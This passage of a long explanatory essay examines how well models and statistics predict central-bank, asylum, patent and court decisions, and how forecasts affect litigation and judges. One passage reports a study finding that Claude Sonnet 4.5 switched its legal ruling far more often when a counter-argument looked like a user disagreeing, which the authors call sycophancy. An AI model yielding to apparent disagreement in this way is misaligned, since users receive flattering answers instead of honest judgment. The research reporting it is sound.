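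After the cutoff, though, the simulation's average error was slightly larger than that of a "no change" forecast. The Fed cut its rate six times in those 22 meetings, by 1.75 points in total, so a forecast of no change missed by only 8.0 hundredths of a point on average. In the 23 meetings from September 2023 on, the simulation got the direction right 18 times, and "no change" would have been right 17 times. This was a quiet period with few meetings, so the simulation may still have some skill, but nearly all of its measured lead comes from years whose outcomes could have been in the model's training data.

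*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design and reported 93.75% accuracy, or 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. Always predicting no change would have been right for nine. The lead is large, but 16 meetings is a small sample, and the models' training text may have included news of some of those decisions.

The simulated committee did worst in 2022, when the Fed raised its rate by three-quarters of a point four times in a row. The simulation predicted increases of about half a point, so it predicted the direction of the new policy correctly but underestimated how far the Fed would depart from its usual steps.

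Membership matters too, at least in the simulation. Kazinnik and Sinclair invented a period of rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, and replaced four of the twelve members with past policymakers. The committee's interest rate ended the year at 4.06% when the four favored high rates and at 2.38% when they favored low rates.

### Asylum rulings and the name of the judge

In asylum cases, much of the predictive power comes from knowing who the judge is. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun and colleagues trained random forests on 602,500 US cases, using facts available when a case opened. Judges granted asylum in 35% of the cases, so always predicting a denial would have been right 65% of the time.

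| What the model knew | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "deny") | 65% | 0.50 |
| The judge | 71% | 0.74 |
| The judge and the applicant's nationality | 76% | 0.82 |
| The same, plus the date of the notice to appear in court | 78% | 0.84 |
| All the opening facts | 82% | 0.88 |

The abstract gives 80% for the judge and nationality alone, but the detailed results support only 76%. The test also used randomly chosen cases instead of only later ones. One of the "opening" facts was whether the applicant had a lawyer, but Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, found that in more than 10% of cases this was settled only after the first hearing.

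Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications*, ran a stricter test using only data available by the date of each decision, and still reached 82% accuracy by 2013. About 40% of the errors involved applicants of one nationality in one court in the early 2000s. According to slides on the work, *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts*, these were Congolese applicants in New York during and after the Second Congo War, which the model had no information about.

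### Why a predictable judge is a warning

The best drug model and the full asylum model both have an AUC of 0.88, but the scores mean very different things, because a drug's approval should depend on its trial results and a refugee's asylum claim should not depend on which judge hears it.

Suppose a court has two judges who each hear half the cases, and half of all applicants win. If both judges follow the evidence and would agree on every case, a forecaster who knows only the judge's name will be right 50% of the time. If one judge grants 90% of claims and the other 10%, the same forecaster will be right 90% of the time. The second court is easier to predict because the outcome depends on which judge an applicant gets.

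Differences between judges are evidence of unequal treatment only if the judges receive similar cases. Immigration courts assign cases roughly at random within each court, so researchers treat differences between judges in the same court as such evidence. If the law were clear, the facts of a case would predict the outcome whichever judge heard it. The effect of an applicant's nationality is harder to interpret than the effect of the judge, because conditions in the applicant's country are legally relevant.

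Dunn and colleagues predicted outcomes with 71% accuracy from the judge's identity alone, but that figure overstates the judge's personal influence because knowing the judge also means knowing the city. Judges in New York granted 51% of claims, while those in Florida granted 23%. An identifier for the hearing, probably its location, gave 67% accuracy by itself.

Other evidence does point to the judges. Dunn and colleagues found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearings before ruling, perhaps because they made up their minds early or because some of them handled simpler or faster dockets. Zambrano describes a study in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that asylum models relied on the hearing date and, above all, on the judge. When they kept only the rulings of six judges, three with consistently high grant rates and three with very low ones, accuracy rose because the models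 had learned the judges' habits, which are easier to learn when they are extreme.

Asylum judges in the same city can differ widely in how often they grant claims. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Los Angeles judges' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 9% to 81%. TRAC's *Asylum Decision Disparity by Immigration Court*, an older table, lists denial rates from 15% to 98% among 17 judges in San Francisco.

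Auerbach and Sobel think such figures on grant rates have unfairly damaged the courts' reputation. The highest and lowest rates are a poor guide to typical judges, and judges who served in different years did not face the same cases. Grant rates also don't measure how often judges agree, since two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or on none.

A study of asylum judges estimated how often two judges would agree by matching each application filed between 2007 and 2014 with another judge who was hearing cases in the same court on the same day. A statistical model estimated how likely each judge was to grant asylum. Nobody can observe what the other judge would have decided, so the estimate depends on how much the unrecorded evidence would have swayed both judges the same way. The judges would have agreed in 73% of cases if that evidence had no effect, and in 78%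 if it mattered as much as the recorded facts. The widest plausible range was 63% to 88%. Large gaps among the busiest judges were mostly confined to six in New York.

The correction is useful, but 78% agreement still means that more than one applicant in five would have had a different result from another judge available that day. Judges who decided by lottery, at their court's overall grant rate, would have agreed 67.5% of the time. Auerbach and Sobel also count withdrawn, abandoned and otherwise closed applications as "not granted", and these made up 60% of the total. Counting them this way is reasonable, since a harsh judge may cause an applicant to withdraw, but it means that much of the agreement concerns cases in which no judge ruled on the claim.

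Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) reach a much harsher conclusion in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*. They attribute 58.5% of the variation in decisions to the political climate and differences between judges, and say the merits of the case matter less. Their data include no information about the merits, so the data can't support that comparison. They also calculate the partisanship score for each ruling partly from the ruling itself, so the result may be partly circular.

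### Patent examiners and the patent appeals board

The outcome of a patent application also depends partly on which examiner gets it. The US Patent and Trademark Office examines more than 600,000 applications a year and assigns them to examiners more or less at random within each technical field. Some examiners grant far more patents than others.

*The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen if many examiners saw the same application. It gave 100 appealed cases to 14 AI examiners built on one language model, with different settings for traits such as strictness and seniority. The most lenient type made a favorable decision, meaning a grant or a request for amendments, 99.5% of the time, and the strictest type 7%. This gap doesn't measure how much real examiners differ, because the strict examiners had instructions to resolve doubts by rejecting. The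 effect of oversight is more informative. When the examiners were told about quality audits and supervision, the favorable rate among the moderate types fell by 13 to 21 percentage points, so a change of policy can shift decisions even when the examiners stay the same.

The simulated examiners' decisions would have been poor predictors of rulings by the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which hears appeals from rejected applicants. On average, 61% of the examiners rejected an application when the Board had upheld its rejection, and 57% did when the Board had reversed it.

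The Board's decisions are also hard to predict directly. *PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on about 15,000 appeals, giving them the applicant's arguments and the examiner's findings and asking them to choose among six outcomes. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 60% of the time. According to *The Patent Lottery*, the Board fully affirms about 60% of the rejections it reviews, so always answering "affirmed" might have done as well. But the share in this set of cases may be closer to 54%, because a model that seems to have answered "affirmed" almost every time was right 54% of the time.

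Even this task was easier than forecasting, because the arguments came from the Board's own decisions, with its opinion removed. Models newer than o3 may do better.

### What a change of administration does to a model

Dunn and colleagues found that the date added little to their asylum forecasts, and concluded that patterns had barely changed over 20 years. They have since changed quickly. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted more than 50% of claims early in President Biden's term, 32% at the end of it, and 5.5% in June 2026, under President Trump. The decline began before the change of administration and then generally accelerated.

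A model trained on the earlier rulings would fail because many of the judges who made them have left and many current judges have made few rulings. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or were fired, equal to 38% of those serving at the end of fiscal 2024. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 had served before Trump took office. Another 217 were so new that TRAC had too few rulings to report on them.

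The judges who stayed also changed. TRAC followed 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points. Suppose one of these judges denied 45% of claims in 2021. A model trained on that year's decisions, with the judge's name as its only input, would forecast a grant every time. If the judge now denies 78% of claims, the model is wrong in 78% of cases. Changes in the mix of cases and the rules probably account for part of the increase, but the model would be wrong whatever the cause.

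Always predicting a denial would have been right 94% of the time in June 2026. A model that still had the 82% accuracy of the older studies would have been 12 points less accurate. Retraining every year, as Chen and Eagel did, would help, but the model could still be up to a year out of date.

A new rule can have a similar effect even when the personnel stay the same. In December 2016, a decision called *Dhanasar* replaced the test that US immigration officials use for one type of work-based visa petition. *ImmigrationReason* (2026), a dataset of immigration appeals, covers decisions from before and after the change, so researchers could use it to measure how badly a model trained on the earlier decisions predicts the later ones. They would first have to remove the opening paragraphs of each decision, because the outcome appears there in modern decisions.

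### Enforcement and the regulation of AI

Asylum judges and interest-rate committees produce an outcome in every case or at every meeting. Enforcement is different, because the regulator chooses whom to pursue. A data-protection authority's fines are usually public, but its decisions not to investigate may leave no public record. A model trained on published fines could learn to estimate how large a fine will be, but not how likely a company is to receive one. There is little evidence on how well anyone can forecast whom a regulator will pursue, and results from drug approval or asylum can't show this.

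The evidence is even thinner for bodies that oversee AI. Most are new and have made few decisions, so there is little data for training or testing a model. A forecaster would have to rely on the wording of the rules and how older regulators have acted, without knowing how strictly the new body will apply its rules.

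## Does a language model's own legal judgment match a court's?

A language model can give a good answer about what the right ruling is and still be wrong about what a particular court will rule. Using the first answer as a prediction is most tempting where past decisions are scarce, as with the new AI regulators, because anyone can give a model the rules and the facts and ask for the right ruling.

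A model that decides asylum claims on their merits should give the same answer whichever judge hears them, but a forecast has to take the judge into account. A forecaster also has to predict the court's mistakes and which cases the court will decide without ruling on the main question.

### Unikowsky's 37 cases

Models and courts disagree often enough that a model's own ruling can be a misleading forecast of the court's. In June 2024 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, the briefs from every argued case the Supreme Court had decided so far in October Term 2023, and asked it to decide them. According to his results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024), Claude agreed with the Court in 27 of 37 cases. In the other ten, Unikowsky was often more persuaded by Claude's analysis than by the Court's. He judged Claude "fully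 capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now".

Claude's training text ended before the term opened, so it could not have recalled these rulings. It matched 27 of the 37, or 73%. But at the Court's long-run reversal rate of about 71%, always answering "reverse" would have matched about 26. The FantasySCOTUS crowd got 83% of cases right over the whole term.

Two of the mismatches show that a model can rule sensibly and still fail to predict the Court's decision. In *Campos-Chaves v. Garland*, an immigration case, the Court split 5–4 and Claude agreed with the four dissenters. In *DeVillier v. Texas*, the parties had asked whether landowners can sue a state directly under the Constitution for taking their property, but the Court sent the case back without answering. Unikowsky says this miss was not Claude's fault, which is fair as a judgment of its legal skill, but it still counts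 as a forecasting error.

Other lawyers share his view of the models' ability. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, tells trial lawyers that AI can already read the briefs in an appeal and draft an opinion quickly and competently. In 2025 Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions the justices had asked him in *Williams v. Reed*, and concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, found many of the answers plausible, though Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that when Unikowsky argued an arbitration case before the Court that March, Justice Alito asked him whether Claude should decide it.

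These lawyers may well be right about the quality of the models' work, but a lawyer or a model can write a good opinion without being able to predict how nine particular justices will vote.

### Thirty-one judges and one appeal

Real rulings are a limited test of a model because each case has only one ruling and nobody can rerun it with different facts. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn avoided this problem by giving 31 US federal judges the same appeal in four versions. The appeal came from a real case at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where a trial court had convicted a general of aiding crimes by an army he supplied. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to show that he had specifically directed his help toward the crimes.

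Each judge received one of two real precedents. One held that specific direction was unnecessary, which favored upholding the conviction, and the other held that it was required, which favored reversal. There were also two invented descriptions of the defendant. In one, he regretted the war's violence and joined a reconciliation commission, and in the other, he mocked the tribunal. His later conduct has little or no bearing on the legal question, although a judge might take remorse as a sign of what he had intended.

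Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each version, with summaries in place of the longest documents. They compared its rulings with those of the judges and of 91 students to whom Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case. Posner and Saran (2025) had posted an earlier version as a working paper, so the two papers are one study. These are the shares that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences they report:

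| Defendant | Precedent favored | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent favored that result and in 76% when it favored reversal. Whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions. The judges, however, upheld the conviction 93% of the time when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% when the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o and the students both decided in a style legal scholars call formalism, which means following the legal rules and ignoring everything else.

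The judges even upheld the conviction more often when the precedent supported overturning it. This is probably due to chance, since each row of the table covers only six to ten judges.

GPT-4o's rulings would not have helped predict these judges' decisions. It upheld the conviction in most runs of every version, so relying on it would have meant predicting "uphold" for all 31 judges. That would have been right for 23 of them, the same score as always predicting "uphold" without reading anything. The mismatch was worst in the first row, where GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs and six of the ten judges disagreed.

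None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran suspect that language models learn the official account of judging, in which rules settle cases, because most of their training text describes it that way. If so, training a model on more opinions won't help much, since opinions leave out some of what influenced the judges. A model trained on votes, such as Stiglitz's, could still pick up these influences.

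### Asking for a prediction instead

Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. They call these answers almost meaningless because the numbers barely changed with the facts. They also report that the average gap between the model and the judges rose from 21 to 23 percentage points.

GPT-4o's predictions do better than its own rulings on the Brier score, which penalizes misplaced certainty (lower is better). If the share of runs in which GPT-4o upheld the conviction is used as its forecast for each judge, it scores about 0.26, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Its predictions of 17 and 18 out of 25 score about 0.20. The whole improvement comes from hedging, since giving every judge a 74% chance of upholding would have scored 0.19. Asking for a prediction made GPT-4o less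 overconfident but didn't help it identify which judges would rule differently.

In another test, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 article "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a murder charge. They then asked it how each judge would rule in the war crimes case, using the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding. GPT-4o predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention. But when they told it to decide the case itself using each philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. This is a good reason to ask a model to predict a court's ruling rather than decide the case itself.

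### Would a better model come closer?

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other settings and with models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In 12 of 14 repeats, the model's rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro was among the furthest from the judges, with an average gap of 58 to 60 points. A model that always followed the precedent would have a gap of 58, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost always.

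GPT-4.1 was the only model closer to the judges. Its gap was 7 points in one test and 25 in another that differed only in the model's randomness setting, so the close match may have been luck.

The newer models mostly read the full documents, while GPT-4o read summaries, so better reasoning isn't the only cause of the larger gaps. Even so, greater legal skill doesn't guarantee better forecasts, because a model that applies precedent more faithfully will differ more from any judge who departs from it.

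Posner and Saran found a similar result when they tested GPT-4o and other models on a second case, about a car accident, that 61 professional judges had already decided. The choice was between applying Kansas law, which caps some damages, and Nebraska law, which doesn't. The models mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy, while neither the law nor sympathy had a detectable effect on the judges.

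Posner and Saran conclude that models are worse judges than human professionals, because the models decide like students and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. Their critics reply that the law requires judges to ignore sympathy, as the models do. Posner expects human judges to stay, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Forecasters don't need to settle this argument, because a model that judges better than the court will still mispredict the court's rulings.

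Both experiments have limits as evidence about real courts. The judges in the war crimes case had an hour, worked with unfamiliar law and had no colleagues to consult. A real appeals panel might have followed the precedent more closely.

### The better advocate often wins

A model that rules on a case also responds to how the lawyers argue it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much, using 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could disagree about it. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges.

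For each pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis calculated

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of times they met. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the other 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. A judge whose rulings never depended on the advocate would score about 0, because each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random. A judge who always sided with the same advocate would score 0.5.

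On average across all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, the weakest, between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this persuasion is proper, because a judge should respond to a better argument. The content of the arguments seemed to matter a little. When the same model argued both sides and only one version had a summary of the points the real lawyers had made, that version won more often in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. It is hard to say how much persuasion is proper, though, because two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the better one only 100 times.

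A lawyer who gives a model a polished brief for her own client and a rough summary of the other side's case is likely to get an answer that favors her client too much. A judge would also hear from the other side's lawyer.

Suttle and Lillis were not testing accuracy, but their results show how often the models leaned toward the side that had actually won. These are the figures for three of the strongest models, with larger reasoning budgets and advocates who had not seen the original arguments:

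| Judge | Cases with a clear lean, of 15 | Lean matched the real winner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 5 |

That is about what coin tosses would get. The cases were few and chosen to be hard, and the models read short summaries and AI-written arguments instead of the real briefs. Still, the models often clearly favored one side, and which side they favored had almost no relation to how the court had ruled.

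### Same case, different prompt

A court's ruling shouldn't depend on the order in which the parties' arguments are presented. When Suttle and Lillis reran some of their trials with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of those trials, depending on the model.

Some of those changes are ordinary variation between runs. Reversing the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer in 11% of trials, but two runs could disagree that often by chance, because it gave its usual answer about nine times in ten when it saw a case without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so chance would explain disagreement in at most 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed its answer in 18%. A small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning changed its answer most often. It had also seemed the hardest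 to persuade, but it was probably guessing much of the time.

A model's ruling can also depend on whether the prompt includes its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis first had models decide cases without arguments, then showed them an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling 11% of the time when the new prompt left out its earlier answer and 55% of the time when the prompt included that answer as part of a dialogue. GPT-5.1's rate was lower with the dialogue, at 11% compared with 17%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, because the argument in the dialogue looked like a user disagreeing with the model.

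Posner and Saran found that changing the question could change GPT-4o's ruling. When they asked it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been correct, it disagreed with the conviction much more often when precedent favored reversal. Sympathy now had a significant effect, but they describe it as the opposite of the effect on judges, with GPT-4o more willing to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction. When they told it to weigh sympathy as real judges do, sympathy again had no significant effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared.

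In a later repeat of the experiment with the same wording and settings, 24 of the 100 original rulings came out differently. Anyone comparing two wordings therefore needs many runs of each to distinguish an effect of the wording from ordinary variation.

The choice of model can matter more than the wording of the question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems were asked whether a client should break a contract for a better deal when the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not ruling on the breach, but their answers can't both be a good guide to what the same court would think of it.

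### Building a model of the judge

If a model's own legal judgment predicts rulings poorly, a forecaster can try to make it imitate the judges instead. In 2023, Hamilton simulated nine justices using copies of GPT-2, an early and weak language model. Each copy read a short description of the case, wrote an opinion and voted, and the majority vote decided the outcome.

The simulated bench got 60% of its 96 test cases right, compared with 54% for a single model trained on the Court's majority opinions. Accuracy for individual justices ranged from 50% for Scalia to 65% for Alito. In the FantasySCOTUS cases from October Terms 2011 to 2016, which cover roughly the same period, always predicting reversal would have been right 64.6% of the time.

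GPT-2 also invented precedents. Because the system still beat chance, Hamilton thought the Court's rulings might not always rest on coherent legal reasons. A score of 60% on 96 cases is too weak to support that conclusion.

Zheng and colleagues tested another way to imitate judges, using profiles of their legal philosophy, which doesn't require a separate model for each judge. The 91% match with the Court in that study was mostly recall, so it isn't evidence of shared legal judgment, but the profiles are more informative. Each profile covers fourteen questions, such as whether a judge puts strict rules above consequences. A language model read a justice's earlier opinions, scored each one −1 or +1 on each question (0 if unclear), and averaged the nonzero scores for each question. For example, three opinions that favored text (−1) and one that favored purpose (+1) would average −0.5.

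When reading opinions, the models agreed with three legally trained annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (69% of the time).

Given an unnamed justice's profile, the models correctly predicted that justice's answer 62% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so 71% of the time. Without a profile they would get exactly 50%, because the test used every case twice, once for a justice in the majority and once for a dissenter. Removing the one question about conservative and liberal politics left about ten of the roughly twelve points of improvement, so ideology wasn't the main source of the gain.

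All of the gain came from dissenters, and the profiles made the models eight points worse at predicting justices in the majority. The profiles therefore mainly moved predictions away from outcomes the models had memorized. A pending case has no outcome to memorize, so the profiles might help more or less than they did here. The models may also have identified some justices from their profiles and used information about them from training.

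## What happens when a court knows it can be predicted?

Litigants, lawyers and judges can all act on a forecast before the court rules, and their actions may make the forecast come true or prove it wrong. Often the parties settle, so there is no ruling.

### Why clear cases settle

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein asked how lawyers' predictions affect which disputes reach a judge. Their article became one of the most cited in legal scholarship, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews its model and the evidence since. In the model, a dispute goes to trial only if no settlement payment would suit both sides better than a trial.

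Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000, and each side would spend $15,000 on a trial or $5,000 on negotiating a settlement. If both lawyers give the plaintiff a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects $75,000 from a trial after costs and will accept a settlement of $80,000 or more. The defendant expects a trial to cost $105,000 and will pay up to $100,000 to settle, so they settle. They also settle if both lawyers put the chance at 10%, because the plaintiff will accept any payment and the defendant will pay up to $20,000.

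Now suppose the plaintiff's lawyer puts the chance at 70% and the defendant's lawyer puts it at 40%. The plaintiff won't take less than $60,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $50,000, so they go to trial. In general, that happens when

p − d > (C − S) / J

where p and d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, C is the total cost of a trial, S the total cost of settling and J the amount at stake. Here the right-hand side is 0.2, so the plaintiff's side has to be more than 20 points more optimistic.

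Priest and Klein then worked out when the two sides are likely to disagree that much. They placed every negligence case on a line from very careful defendants to very careless ones, with the legal standard at one point along it. Each side misjudges where the case lies, by a typical error (one standard deviation) that is the same everywhere on the line. A plaintiff's lawyer who places the case at the standard gives the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning. A defendant's lawyer who places it one standard deviation toward the careful end gives the plaintiff 16%. That 34-point gap is enough for a trial.

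If the two lawyers instead place the case two and three standard deviations toward the careful end, they disagree about the facts by the same amount, but their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning are 2.2% and 0.1%. Those estimates are close enough for the case to settle. Clear cases in the plaintiff's favor settle for the same reason, so the cases left for trial tend to lie near the standard.

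Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs would win about half of trials, whatever the legal standard, if both sides had equal stakes and estimated their chances very accurately. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find a different win rate. Around two-thirds of American disputes settle, not the 99% that Priest and Klein thought, so litigants are probably less accurate than the prediction requires.

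Their more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up well. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review medical malpractice files and judge whether each claim involved an error. Claims that involved an error went to trial 10% of the time, against 23% for the rest. If 600 of 1,000 claims involve an error, 60 of those and 92 of the others go to trial, so 60% of the claims but only 39% of the trials involve an error. A model trained on the trials would classify most malpractice claims as baseless.

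The bias can also run the other way. At one point in the thirteenth century, judges stopped honoring settlements of private criminal prosecutions and took jury verdicts in the settled cases too. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. A study of New York City contingent-fee cases found almost no difference between settlements and the expected value of trial awards. So there is no standard correction for the missing cases. A forecaster would need records of the disputes that settled, which are usually private.

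### Few sure losers

Stiglitz points out that win rates are a poor test of Priest and Klein's idea, because a 50% rate could come from cases that were all close or from a mixture of hopeless cases and certain winners. The Experience Model gives each case a probability before the ruling, which is closer to the information the parties had when they decided whether to settle. For OT2024, the forecast probabilities of reversal clustered around an average of 0.65. There were few sure losers on either side, and fewest among the parties asking for a reversal. Stiglitz sees this as broad support for Priest and Klein, and attributes the shift above 0.5 to certiorari.

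But a model that can't tell cases apart will also produce a cluster. The Experience Model can tell them apart to some extent, yet it missed eight of the 15 affirmances, and some of the cases it put near 0.65 may have looked clear to the lawyers involved. As a stronger test, Stiglitz suggests training a model only on information available for every appeal, then comparing its forecasts for cases that went on to the Supreme Court with those for cases that ended in the appeals courts.

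He also thinks that the Supreme Court's cases are probably the least predictable in the legal system. If so, 82% is a better score than it looks, but the model was trained on almost no ordinary disputes. It would probably give someone who lost a routine appeal a chance of reversal above 50%, because it learned only from cases the justices had chosen to hear.

Widespread forecasting would further narrow the kinds of disputes that reach court. If both sides trust the same forecast, their estimates of the outcome match, and even a 50–50 case settles. Stiglitz cites an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett in which forecasts of legal outcomes brought the parties' beliefs closer together. Courts would be left with disputes in which one side distrusts the forecast or wants a ruling more than money, and these may be very different from the cases used to train the model.

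The result is different if only one side can afford a good forecast. Suppose half of all defendants have an 80% chance of losing $100,000 at trial and the other half have a 20% chance, and only the defendants know which group they are in. A trial costs each side $10,000 and settling is free. A plaintiff who demands $30,000 will get it from every defendant. If plaintiffs demand $90,000 instead, the first group will pay and the second will go to trial, so plaintiffs do better, averaging $50,000 after trial costs. They then win only 20% of trials, although they would have won 50% if every case had been tried.

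### Forecasts that make themselves true

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for forecasts that change the outcome they are about. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) mentions house prices as an example. If the property website Zillow estimates that a house is worth $500,000, buyers and sellers may bargain around that figure, and the house sells for about that much partly because of the estimate. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid a road that is supposed to be jammed and it stays clear.

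Suppose a judge is undecided on a close appeal and defers to a published forecast. She will probably reverse if it gives a 90% chance of reversal and affirm if it gives a 90% chance of affirmance. Either forecast would look excellent afterwards, but its accuracy wouldn't show whether the forecaster had foreseen the ruling or caused it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this kind of influence made authoritative economic forecasts impossible. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can look for a number that is still right after people have reacted to it. Suppose a contrary judge's chance of reversing is 90% minus half of the published probability. A forecast of 90% would be badly wrong, because the true chance would fall to 45%, but a forecast of 60% would be exactly right. Such a number exists whenever small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Perdomo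 (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are always possible, however they influence events, but adds that they are often undesirable. The forecast for the deferential judge, for example, is accurate only because it has replaced her judgment.

### What the justices think of it

Chief Justice Roberts has expressed a similar worry. At Rice University in March 2026, he suggested that judges would need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026). Stiglitz takes "disagree" to mean ruling against a confident prediction of who will win, though Roberts may have meant disagreeing with AI's answers in general.

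The Supreme Court is probably the court least exposed to pressure from forecasts, because its justices have life tenure and no court above them. A trial judge who dislikes being overturned has much more reason to care about a forecast of what the appeals court will do. Justice Barrett said in May that the Court doesn't use AI because of security concerns (Fischer, 2026, *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*). There is no good evidence yet that a forecast has changed a justice's vote, and such evidence would be hard to get, because nobody can observe how the justice would have voted without the forecast.

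In April 2026, Justice Sotomayor said to law students at the University of Alabama that a colleague had told her about a computer system with a very high success rate at predicting the Court's rulings. She called this a bad thing because it showed "we're way too predictable", and she worried that the justices might not be opening their minds enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*.

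A high success rate is weak evidence for that worry. Most of the Experience Model's 82% reflects how often the Court reverses, which requires no knowledge of how any justice thinks. Sotomayor's own votes were among the easiest to predict even after allowing for how often she votes to reverse, but a justice who reads the law the same way in every case will also be predictable, and arguably should be. Her worry would be more serious if a model could predict the votes equally well without using the oral arguments. The Experience Model did worse without them, though that doesn't prove the arguments changed any minds.

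If the justices did react to being predictable, some might try to vote or write less predictably, and forecasts would become less accurate for that reason alone.

Lawyers can use predictions to try to change the outcome. Neal Katyal has said that the AI tool he used to prepare for the tariff case "predicted a possible escape route" for winning over Roberts, and that he shaped his argument around it. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* says his account may be overstated, but argues that such tools favor advocates over the Court. Most Supreme Court advocates argue between five and 20 cases in a career, and even the current leader, Paul Clement, has argued 124. A justice may hear 70 a term for over two decades, so a model has far more data on the justices than on the lawyers. Among litigants, the tools favor those who can pay for them.

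### Who controls the data

Courts and legislatures can make forecasting easier or harder by deciding what to publish and when. In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. France was then opening its court decisions to the public as data, and the Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to litigants choosing their courts strategically.

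The ban covers judges' identities but not forecasting itself, so Zambrano could still train one model per judge by disguising the names. Such work can show that judges differ, but a parent in a custody dispute can't use it to learn how the judge assigned to the case tends to rule. An experienced local lawyer may know that already, so the ban probably matters most to people who can't afford one.

France's ban on analyzing judges by name also protects them from legitimate criticism. Researchers could show how much the outcome of a US asylum claim depends on the judge because US records include the name of the judge who decided each case. In France, publishing tables like TRAC's, which list denial rates by named judge, would be a crime.

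Some American courts have announced their judges early to encourage settlement. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, names its three-judge panels about two months before argument. Its judges hoped that parties might settle to avoid certain panels, although Judge Edwards, who explained the policy, disputed that the panel affected the result. The Eighth Circuit gives about a month's notice, many circuits give one or two weeks, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits have named the judges only on the morning of argument.

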